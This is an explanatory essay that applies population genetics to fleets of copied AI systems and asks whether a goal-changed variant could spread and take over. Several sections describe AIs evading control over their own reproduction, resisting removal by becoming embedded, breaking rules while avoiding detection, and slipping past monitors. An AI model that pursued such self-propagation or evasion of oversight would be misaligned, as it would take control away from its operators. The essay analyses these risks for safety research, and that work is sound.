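# Mutation, selection and drift in populations of AI copies: would a defecting goal take over?

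## AI copy populations and the vocabulary of population genetics

Population genetics studies how the shares of inherited variants in a population change from one generation to the next. Its founders, among them Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, worked out most of the basic models in the first half of the twentieth century, before anyone knew the molecular details of heredity (Pritchard 2023, *Natural selection*). They could do this because the models require only a population of things that give rise to copies of themselves, with occasional mistakes. A population of AI systems can fit that description. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer can copy like any other file.

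A fleet might contain a trillion identical copies of one AI, all working towards the same goal, with new copies replacing old ones every day. A program called the scheduler picks which copies to duplicate. Suppose a hardware fault alters a few numbers in one stored copy, which still works but now pursues a different goal, and the scheduler goes on duplicating copies as before. The altered copy's descendants may die out within days, persist as a tiny minority, or spread until no copy with the old goal is left. The question is which outcome to expect if the fleet lasts for millions or billions of years.

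A *copy* is one stored or running instance of an AI, made from an earlier instance or from a stored file. A *generation* is the average time in which new copies replace the existing ones, which is one day in this fleet. A *defecting variant* is a copy with a heritable change that makes it pursue a goal other than the original one, together with the descendants that carry the change. The new goal need not be malicious. A variant that aims to count prime numbers is defecting, and so is one that aims to seize the data centre.

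### Errors that copying passes on

A *heritable error* is a change that an AI copy passes on to its own copies, the fleet's counterpart of a genetic mutation. Many computer faults are not heritable. If a stray particle flips a bit in a processor while a copy is working out an answer, the answer may be wrong, and the copy may even briefly act against its own goal, but the stored weights don't change, so the next copy doesn't inherit the error. If the particle instead flips a bit in the stored weights, every later copy of that file carries the flipped bit unless something detects and repairs it.

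Whether an error is heritable depends partly on how the fleet starts new instances. A fault in a running instance's working memory ends with that instance if every new instance starts from an archived file, but it is heritable if the fleet clones running instances, memory included. The *goal-changing error rate*, u, is the rate per copy per generation of heritable errors that produce a defecting variant.

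Chance, like selection, can change the make-up of a population only if its members differ in something they pass on. Philosophers have often illustrated evolutionary chance with identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other lives to have children, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* objects that the example is misleading for this reason. In a fleet of identical AI copies, a power cut that destroys a billion of them makes the fleet smaller but does not change its composition.

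### When selection acts

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later individuals tend to resemble the ones they derive from, and that different variants propagate at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In the fleet, the hardware fault caused the variation, and copying the weights provides the heredity. The third condition depends on the scheduler. If the scheduler favours copies that finish more work, and the defecting copies finish more work because of their changed goal, the variant spreads by selection.

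Selection requires variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, and it stops if any of the three is missing. Perfect copying would leave no variation. If a fleet reloaded every copy from one uncorrupted original each morning, the copies would vary during the day but would not pass on their differences. If a scheduler made exactly one successor for every copy, selection could not make any variant more common, however much the copies differed. Hendrycks thinks that AIs will meet the conditions easily, partly because heredity requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. He also points out that the relevant measure of time is generations rather than years. AIs that replaced one another every few minutes could pass through millions of generations within a human lifetime.

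Biologists measure the strength of selection through *fitness*, the expected number of offspring that an individual of a given type has one generation later. An AI copy's offspring are the copies derived from it. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional difference in fitness between a variant and the original. If s is 0.001 and 1,000 original copies leave 1,000 successors, then 1,000 defecting copies leave 1,001 on average. A negative s means the variant leaves fewer successors than the original, and an s of zero means it is neutral. Small advantages compound, so at an s of 0.001 the variant's numbers double relative to the original's about every 693 generations, which is less than two years in a fleet with daily copying. According to Pritchard, the most strongly advantageous variants in humans have an s of up to about 0.03.

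The value of s depends on what the new goal leads a variant to do. The prime-counting variant would probably neglect the work the scheduler rewards, and so leave fewer successors. A variant that aims to acquire computing time might leave more, provided the scheduler let it keep what it acquired.

### A lottery among ten copies

A variant can also spread without any advantage. *Drift* is the change in a variant's share caused by chance differences in which copies the scheduler duplicates. Pritchard (2023), in *Genetic Drift*, explains the standard model, called the Wright-Fisher model, as repeated draws from a bag containing every member of the current generation. Each draw takes one member at random, and its type is added to a list before it goes back into the bag. The draws continue until the list is as long as the population, and the list is then the next generation. Because each member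 goes back after being drawn, some appear on the list several times and others never.

Ten copies, numbered 0 to 9, are enough to show this. We can choose the parent of each new copy using successive decimals of pi, which behave much like random digits. The first ten are 1415926535, so copy 5 gets three successors, copy 1 gets two, copies 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 get one each, and copies 0, 7 and 8 get none. We then number the new copies 0 to 9 in the order they were drawn and repeat the process with the next ten decimals. Copy 9 in the first generation is the defecting variant, and its goal doesn't affect the draw.

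| Generation | Descendants of copy 3 | Descendants of copy 5 | Descendants of copy 9 (defecting) | Founding copies with any descendants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

After three generations, copy 5 appears to be winning. After twelve, the defecting line holds six of the ten places, but the copies' goals had no effect on this result. If copy 4 had been the defecting one, its line would have disappeared in the second draw. If the lottery continues with no new errors, one founding line will eventually hold all ten places. This outcome is *fixation*, in which every member of the population descends from one variant and carries its change. Since the draw treats all ten founders alike, each began with a one in ten chance of fixation. In general,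 a neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its present share of the population.

The shares move more slowly in a larger population. In a population of N copies, the share p of a neutral variant changes each generation by a random amount with mean zero and variance p(1 − p)/N. (Pritchard writes 2N instead of N because humans carry two copies of each gene.) If a variant holds half the population, its share typically changes by about 16 percentage points in a population of ten copies and about 0.00005 percentage points in a population of a trillion.

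A large fleet does not protect a new variant from chance, because the variant starts as a single copy. That copy has more than a one-in-three chance of leaving no successor in the first draw, whether the fleet has ten copies or a trillion. Even a real advantage helps little at this stage. In a simulation that Pritchard reports, 1,000 new variants each started from a single copy with a 1 percent advantage, and only 11 reached fixation. Nearly all of the others were lost by chance while they were still rare.

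Philosophers of biology disagree about whether those favoured variants were eliminated by drift or by selection with an unlucky result. The Stanford entry describes Roberta Millstein's view that drift is a process in which heritable differences play no causal part in who reproduces. On her account, the favoured variants were under selection throughout, and selection sometimes has improbable outcomes. Robert Brandon counts any departure from the expected numbers through sampling error as drift. The arithmetic is the same on both accounts, but Brandon's usage is more convenient for a fleet of copies because it lets drift act on favoured and disfavoured variants as well as neutral ones.

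### Counting the population

*Population size*, N, is the number of copies that exist. It is often the wrong number to put into the formulas, because they assume that every individual has the same chance of reproducing, which is not true of any real population. In some elephant seal colonies a few males father most of the pups, so chance has a much stronger effect than you would expect from N. Biologists therefore use the *effective population size*, Ne, which is the size of an idealised Wright-Fisher population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. The two numbers can differ greatly. There are about eight billion people, yet *An addendum on effective population size* puts the human Ne on the order of ten thousand, partly because the human population grew so much so recently.

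Fleets of AI copies could show an even wider gap between actual and effective population size (Ne). Suppose a fleet holds a trillion copies in 999 of every thousand generations, but in the remaining one its operators rebuild it from a thousand archived files. Ne is then about a million, because the small generations dominate the average (the usual approximation is the harmonic mean). Ne also depends on how many files serve as parents. If a single master file seeds a whole data centre, an undetected error in that file reaches every machine at once, without having to spread by chance over many generations. Under the Wright-Fisher model, it is practically impossible for one parent to leave so large a share of the copies. Other models of drift allow it, and the Stanford entry reports Hayley Clatterbuck's argument that the choice between such models changes the predictions, so Wright-Fisher should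 not stand in for drift in general.

The effective population size, Ne, determines how large a selective advantage, s, must be to outweigh chance. By Pritchard's rule of thumb, applied here to AI copies, drift nearly overwhelms selection when Ne multiplied by s is about 1 or less. If s is 0.001, that means an effective size of about a thousand or less. In a fleet with an Ne anywhere near a trillion, drift has almost no effect on the fate of a variant that has already become common.

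### Changes that are not errors

The discussion so far treats a change of goal as a copying error, but AI copies can change in other ways. A copy may learn on the job, and if the fleet saves its updated weights and duplicates them, what it learned becomes heritable. A copy may also help to design its successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) stresses how much this differs from biology. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI's redesign of its descendants is directed and may leave little resemblance after one generation, so Harris replaces the random walk of the standard models with a one-way tree of possible programs. Models of random mutation therefore cover only some of the ways a fleet's goals could change. Those goals might shift every week through learning even if the fleet copied its files almost perfectly.

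### The reference case

Numbers make it easier to see where opinions about such a fleet part company. A single set of values can serve throughout:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Population size (N) | 10^12 copies |
| Generation | one day |
| Goal-changing error rate (u) | 10^-20 per copy per generation |
| Selection coefficient (s) | +10^-3 or −10^-3 |

These values are illustrative, not estimates for any existing or predicted fleet, and a realistic value for any of them might differ by many orders of magnitude. The error rate is the least reliable, because it is the product of how often an uncorrected error ends up in a stored copy and what fraction of such errors leave a working AI with a different goal.

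Multiplying N by u gives 10^-8 new defecting variants a day across the fleet, or one in roughly 270,000 years. About four would arise in a million years and about 3,650 in a billion, though most would disappear soon afterwards. So even an error rate this low supplies variants for selection and drift to act on, though very slowly.

There are three competing views of what happens then. The first is that error correction can make copying so exact that the original goal lasts as long as the fleet does. The second, which draws on arguments like Hendrycks's, is that if the fleet lasts long enough, some variant with a copying advantage will appear and selection will carry it to fixation. The third is that the outcome depends on who controls copying. In Harris's model, humans decide which AIs receive computing resources. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, likewise separates "breeder"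 scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

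## The case that error correction can fix goals for billions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that a goal could outlast every copy that holds it. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would probably let an institution pursue one set of values for millions or even trillions of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

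### From stored minds to majority votes

The argument begins with how a goal is stored. Writing preserves only what the writer thought to put down, so we can't find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. But if an institution archives an AI that understands the institution's founding goal, it can restart that AI a million years later, describe the new situation and ask how the goal applies. The goal can be very complicated, because the AI is stored as a string of bits however complicated the goal is.

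A computer can restore bits exactly. A stored charge that has leaked a little still reads as a 1, and the machine can write back a full 1, whereas a continuous quantity that has shifted a little leaves no trace of its old value. Larger faults flip the bit, and correcting them requires redundancy. If the computer stores each bit several times and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies of the bit. More sophisticated codes need much less extra space. For long messages, the noisy-channel theorem guarantees that some code can make the error probability as low as you like while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor.

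An AI also has to compute, and errors can arise at many points in a long calculation and spread. The simplest protection is to break the calculation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and feed the most common output into the next part. Each extra run cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a constant factor. For a calculation with w operations, the number of runs per part therefore only needs to grow with log(w), and the total work grows with w log(w). Going from 10^12 operations to 10^24 roughly doubles the number of runs per part. The step that picks the most common output can fail too, but engineers can design the procedure so that this is unlikely to affect a large fraction of the hardware at once.

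None of this helps if an earthquake destroys the data centre, so the institution also keeps backups in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy every copy.

The last part of the argument deals with the new facts and habits an AI picks up as it works, which might shift its goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution reset its AIs to a tested state as often as their work allows. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the answer. If chance differences in experience have led a few AIs astray, a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds will overrule them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar safeguard, in which the institution reloads the original AI to check whether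 its working AIs still hold their original goals. In earlier work on emulated human minds, Shulman had considered a more drastic version, in which copies would consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values could drift.

In population genetics terms, storage and voting reduce the supply of variation. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about computer viruses that might arise without a designer. They argue that biological diseases evolve because DNA and RNA copying occasionally goes wrong, and that error correction could reduce the rate of such errors in digital copying to practically zero.

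### How many stored bits a billion years requires

For a large fleet over a long period, "practically zero" has to be quantified. A reader asked Finnveden how much extra storage would keep a petabyte free of errors for a billion years with 99 percent confidence. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, enough to store about 500 neural networks with a trillion two-byte weights each.

Finnveden started from a rate of 1.5 × 10^-11 flips per bit per day. A billion years is 3.65 × 10^11 days, so an unprotected bit would flip about 5.5 times on average, and its chance of never flipping is about 0.4 percent.

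Suppose the computer stores each bit three times and, once a day, resets all three copies to the majority value. The vote goes wrong only if two of the three flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^2, or 7 × 10^-22. Over a billion years, the chance is about 2.5 × 10^-10 for each original bit, which means about two million errors in a petabyte (Finnveden gives a million as a round figure). With five copies of each bit, three must flip on the same day, which can happen in ten ways. The whole petabyte then has about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving the billion years intact.

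The reference fleet has a trillion copies. If each is a separate petabyte that never compares itself with the others, the expected number of errors is a trillion times larger:

| Stored bits per original bit | Expected errors in one petabyte over a billion years | Expected errors in 10^12 petabyte copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 10^-4 | 10^8 |
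| 7 | 5 × 10^-15 | 0.005 |

Five-fold voting is enough for one archive but fails about a hundred million times across the fleet. With seven-fold voting, the chance of even one error anywhere in the fleet in a billion years is one in 200.

The reference error rate, u, is 10^-20 per copy per generation. Five-fold voting leaves about 3 × 10^-16 uncorrected errors per copy per day. If one in 27,000 of these errors changed the AI's goal, the rate of goal changes would equal u. Seven-fold voting leaves about 10^-26 uncorrected errors per copy per day, so the rate would be far below u even if every error changed the goal.

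The failure rate also depends on how often the computer holds the vote. With a monthly vote instead of a daily one, more flips build up before each repair, and the five-fold scheme fails about 900 times as often. But if votes are very frequent, mistakes in the resetting might outnumber the flips it repairs.

Finnveden also did a similar calculation for the loss of whole archives. It assumes that there are five archives in different places, that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed on any given day, and that the institution replaces a lost one within a day. The chance that at least one is intact at every moment for a billion years is then about 99.96 percent. Together with five-fold voting, this takes 25 times the original storage, which is a small burden for a few crucial files but might be a real handicap if every file needed it.

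The rate of 1.5 × 10^-11 came from an answer on a programming forum, and it describes working memory, which Finnveden thinks is less stable than storage drives. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. If it were ten times as high, a fleet storing seven copies of each bit would have about 50 expected errors in a billion years instead of 0.005, and storing nine copies would reduce that to about 3 × 10^-8.

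The seven-fold calculation depends heavily on independence, because it multiplies the chances of separate flips, which is valid only if the flips have no common cause. A fault in shared software or hardware that corrupted most of the stored bits together would be about 10^14 times as frequent as the calculated failures, even if it struck a given copy only once in a billion years. Extra stored bits exposed to the same fault would not help. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer.

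Formation Research, a group that studies how values and institutions could become permanent, agrees that digital values could last indefinitely without error. But it says nobody has worked explicitly on these error-correction properties since *AGI and Lock-in*. It also proposes introducing errors deliberately, because adding random noise to the weights of an AI that was holding a harmful regime in place might weaken the AI's control.

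### Copying without much evolution

Suppose some errors get through anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave a different reason to doubt that takeover would follow. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) he was answering Perry Metzger, who thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravity. According to Metzger, selection will exist wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that the useful question is how much selection there will be, and he answered it with the Price equation:

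change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

The trait can be anything measurable. For the fleet, we can score each defecting copy 1 and every other copy 0, so the average trait is the share of defecting copies. Relative fitness is a copy's expected number of successors divided by the fleet's average. We divide by the average because a trait that helps every copy equally doesn't spread. If a defecting copy did something that doubled the whole fleet's computing budget, its own share of the fleet would stay the same. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and it is zero if either doesn't vary.

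When a defecting variant with a small advantage s holds a share p of the fleet, the covariance is approximately s × p × (1 − p). If s is 0.001 and p is one half, the share rises by about 0.025 percentage points a day. The simple equation assumes that offspring inherit the trait faithfully. If they don't, the equation needs a correction term for the average change between parent and offspring, which includes the effect of new goal-changing errors.

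Yudkowsky stresses the difference between covariance and correlation. Two quantities can be almost perfectly correlated and still have a tiny covariance if one of them hardly varies. So a designer can weaken selection by keeping the differences between copies small, without having to eliminate them.

From this he derives conditions for selection strong enough to build complex adaptations, which are stricter than Lewontin's three. The variation must be substantial, characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and even distant descendants must inherit them accurately. New individuals must frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population, and all of this must hold through many generations. Corporations compete and sometimes produce offshoots, but the offshoots don't inherit characteristics accurately enough. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble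 it, no more than about four generations' worth of selection can accumulate.

Accurate copying is one of the conditions for evolution on this list, which complicates the case that error correction can fix the goals of AI copies. DNA accumulates adaptations because it is copied with only about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A fleet with far more accurate copying would pass on a defecting variant as faithfully as the original. Accuracy protects the goal by making the first variant rare, but not once an advantageous variant has become established.

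A design that Yudkowsky takes from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, would make such variants rarer still. It is meant for tiny machines that build copies of themselves, and it encrypts their building instructions so that flipping any one bit scrambles the entire decrypted text. A machine built from instructions with an error then doesn't work, when it might otherwise have worked slightly differently. Each machine also passes the original encrypted instructions to its offspring, so they don't inherit damage to its body. For AI, this would mean encrypting the archived weights and starting every new copy from the archive. A commenter asked why a simple checksum wouldn't do, and another replied that a machine might keep working if its checksum test broke, but couldn't read its instructions if its decryption routine broke.

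Encryption does not cover errors outside the instructions. A faulty robot arm might build another arm with the same fault, and Yudkowsky calls such errors "prions", after the misfolded proteins that spread by contact. In the fleet, a prion might be a fault in the program that loads the weights. Yudkowsky expects prions to make little difference to reproduction, and gives the example of a machine that copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

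His last point is that selection slows when there is little turnover. A population that doubles each generation grows from one member to a trillion in 40 generations, so it soon uses up the available material. After that, individuals must die to make room for new ones if selection is to continue. If durable machines used up all the material on Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. This limit does not apply to the reference fleet, which replaces all its copies daily and so goes through 365 billion generations in a billion years. Its designers could avoid most of that turnover by letting copies run until their hardware failed.

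A commenter under the post pointed out that a dangerous change need not be complex, even though the conditions may be necessary for complex adaptations. Suppose self-copying machines carry a separate circuit that stops them from replicating beyond a set limit, and one mutation disables it. The mutant's descendants would multiply exponentially because they already have everything they need to replicate. An AI copy might likewise become dangerous just by losing a restraint. We think this objection shows that Yudkowsky's full list can't be used as a guarantee against dangerous changes. It doesn't undermine the Price equation, and encryption remains useful provided the scrambling disables the whole machine and not just the circuit that restrains it.

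### Changes that involve no error

Error correction does not stop a goal from changing through learning, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. If an AI updates its weights exactly as its learning program prescribes, there is no error to correct. Seven machines that ran the same update would get the same result, and the system would then preserve the new goal as reliably as the old one.

This would matter less if an AI's goal were stored in a separate file that learning never changed. But human values seem more like a mixture of many intuitions and habits of thought, and the same may be true of an AI's values. Even a separate goal has to refer to concepts that the AI uses elsewhere. An AI whose goal is to preserve democracy may come to understand "democracy" differently after a thousand years of political change, and it is then unclear whether its goal has changed.

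Resets and votes reduce drift in the AIs' values but don't eliminate it. A freshly started copy of the original AI can't judge a new situation until someone explains it, and the explanation may change the copy's values. A majority vote cancels random drift, but if the same experience pushes every copy in the same direction, the majority drifts too. Finnveden and colleagues note that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. They think it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less certain of this than of the argument about storage, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

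## The case that selection will favour defecting copies in the end

Even very good error correction leaves some chance of failure, and only one defecting variant has to succeed for the original goal to be displaced. If a variant takes over because the scheduler duplicates it more often, the original goal is unlikely to come back, since a copy that reverted to it would be duplicated less often.

If a fleet has a 0.1 percent chance of takeover in any million years, its chance of takeover is 63 percent within a billion years and 99.995 percent within ten billion. Better engineering that cut the risk to a tenth would only make the wait ten times as long. In its strongest form, the view requires only imperfect copying, a scheduler that copies some variant more than the rest, and enough time.

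This arithmetic holds only if the risk stays constant. If the fleet halved its risk every million years, the total chance of takeover would never exceed about 0.2 percent. The wait could also be very long. With seven-fold voting, the first uncorrected storage error anywhere in the reference fleet would occur after about 200 billion years on average, more than ten times the present age of the universe. The best-known arguments for this view therefore rely on sources of variation other than stray bit flips.

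### Variation that people and AIs introduce on purpose

Hendrycks accepts that an AI could copy itself perfectly and without limit, but he expects AIs to vary because people will want different ones. Companies will adapt a general model to their own work, and armies will want models of their own. Groups of different models also tend to make more accurate predictions than a single model. Clones share every weakness, so a rival that finds a way to defeat one copy can defeat them all. An AI facing competitors might therefore make its successors slightly different from itself, and the operators of a trillion identical copies would have the same reason to vary them.

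Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, can happen without copying a file. An AI can imitate an earlier one, or its developers can train it from scratch on the same data and environments. Error-correcting codes on the stored weights would not affect this kind of inheritance.

Most of the argument concerns fitness. Suppose two AIs do equally good work, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. Their owners are more likely to remove the first, whether or not either AI cares about surviving. Or suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI has all the law-abiding one's options and a few more, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI propagate its own information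 at the expense of others, even if the AI doesn't intend to.

He concludes that natural selection among AIs is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and face strong economic or military competition, though he grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent that competition. A fleet with one owner and one goal is closer to a scenario he dismisses as too optimistic, in which a single trustworthy laboratory supplies the world's AI. His argument applies to such a fleet only if its copies compete with one another for something, such as computing time or scheduling priority.

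### Breeding and open competition

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (abstract in The Living Library), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels call an AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such an AI succeeds when people or other programs reuse, adapt or deploy it more than its alternatives.

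Their breeder scenario, in which humans control reproduction, is already happening. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves language model prompts through repeated variation and selection. In the ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they persist, take resources or evade restrictions.

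The main evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs in it copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. The only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, so the programs became shorter and faster to copy. Then parasites appeared, which had lost part of their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes the hyper-parasites and immune programs that followed. Ray had not written any of these strategies. An AI fleet might go the same way if its scheduler copied whatever occupied memory, because copies that dropped the fleet's original work would have more time to spread. But Ray deliberately made copying in Tierra unreliable,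 so it is weak evidence of how soon parasites would appear in a fleet with nearly perfect copying.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding could fail too. Farmers have bred cattle for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait helps the organism escape from the farmer. Developers will breed AIs for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the paper also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This comparison works best where variants are plentiful, and the reference fleet produces only one defecting variant in about 270,000 years, whereas a large bacterial population produces new mutants every day. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's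 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeders can test only an AI's behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

They expect AIs to evolve much faster than living things do, because AIs can inherit what earlier ones learned, and because an AI that understands code can work out which changes are likely to help, or borrow them from another AI, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

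The paper's claims about the present are more cautious. It notes that people still maintain the machines that AIs run on, that self-improving agents mostly remain in closed test environments, and that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario.

### Feedback that no controller monitors

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who draws on the philosopher Forrest Landry's work, makes a more general argument that would apply even to a fleet run by a very capable controller.

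A controller works through feedback by detecting what a component is doing, predicting the consequences, comparing them with its goal and then intervening. Its sensors, computing power and means of intervening are all limited. Evolution also works through feedback, but without these limits. Any effect that a component has on its surroundings can matter if it makes the component more likely to persist or multiply. Ellen concludes that a controller can correct only a tiny part of this feedback, and that the part shrinks as the system gains components.

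An altered copy might happen to save its files in a format that the backup program duplicates twice. Its descendants would then multiply, even though nobody had rewarded the change. The fleet's monitors check the quality of each copy's work, so they would not detect the change, which nobody had thought to look for.

A reader in the same online discussion objected that Ellen had largely asserted, rather than proven, that evolutionary pressure will overwhelm control. Ellen answered that a critic would first have to show that the evolutionary forces are simple enough for the system to model and correct. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, which is odd because Ellen is the one claiming that control must fail. A controller also doesn't always need to predict effects to prevent selection. If it compares every stored copy with the archive and deletes those that differ, it will remove the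 altered copy in the example without knowing anything about backup formats.

The argument has more force for inherited faults outside the archive, like Yudkowsky's prions, which a controller that checks only weight files would miss.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

The arguments so far all rest on analogy or general principles. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) instead observed a small population of AI agents as it evolved. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. For 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, made up of multiplications of five-digit numbers.

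Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned what the market rewarded, so they could not have planned their response to it.

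An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start of the token market, would go bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote fewer than 100 would never go bankrupt.

Change could have come from selection or from biases in the model that rewrote the prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition, in which the program randomly chose two agents to remove each round and randomly chose the parents. They ran each condition ten times.

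| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

In the token market, the surviving prompts instructed agents to be silent and show no reasoning. Every agent still submitted an answer in every round, but by the end about nine in ten answers were wrong. The market had never rewarded wrong answers, but agents that write less also reason less, so selection for short answers made their arithmetic worse. A change of goal could spread through an AI fleet in the same way. If a variant happened to use less computing time and the scheduler favoured copies that used less, the variant would have a positive selection coefficient even though its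 new goal gave it no advantage.

In the neutral runs, which had no selection, accuracy and token use both rose. This suggests that the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate, although ten runs were too few to establish this. The changes in the token market went in the opposite direction to any such bias. After comparing the markets with the neutral runs, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both of those changes to selection, along with the other market's rise in accuracy but not its rise in token use. The family trees fit this reading, since the whole final population descended from one founding agent in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the neutral runs.

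All this happened within very few generations. The token market replaced about two agents per round, or about two and a half times its population over 25 rounds. The market with fines replaced less than one full population.

The weights never changed, but this gave no protection because the agents also inherited their prompts. Preserving a fleet's goal therefore requires protecting everything that new copies inherit. But a fleet's operators could do that by archiving one fixed prompt along with the weights. The researchers deliberately created the variation by having a model rewrite every inherited prompt. They also wrote the rule for replacing bankrupt agents and tuned some of the settings in a pilot. The experiment is good evidence that selection acts quickly when variants are plentiful, but it doesn't estimate how often variants would arise in a fleet designed to prevent them.

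### What the claims assume about u, s and N

Translated into the terms of population genetics, the claims look like this:

| | Error rate (u) | Selection coefficient (s) | Population size (N) | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 10^-20 | +10^-3 or −10^-3 | 10^12 | One day |
| Hendrycks | High, mostly from deliberate changes | Positive for selfish variants, size left open | Many varied AIs | 2.5 seconds to 42 minutes |
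| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | High, from inherited learning and redesign | Positive for selfish variants in ecosystems | No figure | Far shorter than in biology |
| Ellen | Above zero in channels that nobody checks | Positive for some variant under any controller | Large and growing | No figure |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Every new agent has a rewritten prompt | Large, but not calculated | 20 | About 10 or 27 rounds |

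The generation times in Hendrycks's row come from dividing an 80-year human lifetime by his "millions or billions" of generations. Shorter generations speed up selection, but they don't necessarily produce variants faster. If errors come from bits flipping in storage, a fleet that copies itself a thousand times a day gets no more errors per day than one that copies itself once a day.

Only the experiment measured any values, and its "error rate" counts every change of wording, whether or not the agent's goal changed. The other sources assume values for u and s. Rana and Singh (2026) make a related complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They think regulators will struggle to use the line between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

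The assumption that some variants have a positive s matters most at low error rates. The reference fleet produces about 3,650 defecting variants in a billion years. If one in ten had a copying advantage, about 365 variants could spread by selection and replace the original goal. If only one in 100,000 had an advantage, the chance of such a variant arising would be under 4 percent, and any that did arise would probably disappear while still rare.

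Deliberate redesign could change this completely. If learning or redesign gave one copy in a trillion a new goal each day, u would be 10^-12, and the fleet would produce 365 billion defecting variants in a billion years. Even if only one in 100,000 of those variants had an advantage, there would be more than three million of them.

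## The case that control over copying decides what is selected

The scheduler's rule decides whether any of the three million variants has a copying advantage that could threaten the original goal. The prime-counting variant would probably do badly under a scheduler that rewards finished work, but it might do well under one that rewards low electricity use. The fleet's operators can change the sign of s by changing the rule, without modifying the copies.

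In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this point against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, while other breeders set out to produce fighting dogs and succeeded. Selfishness is common in the wild because an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring, but this needn't be true when a person decides which animals reproduce. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AIs will undergo natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then predicts the results of blind selection.

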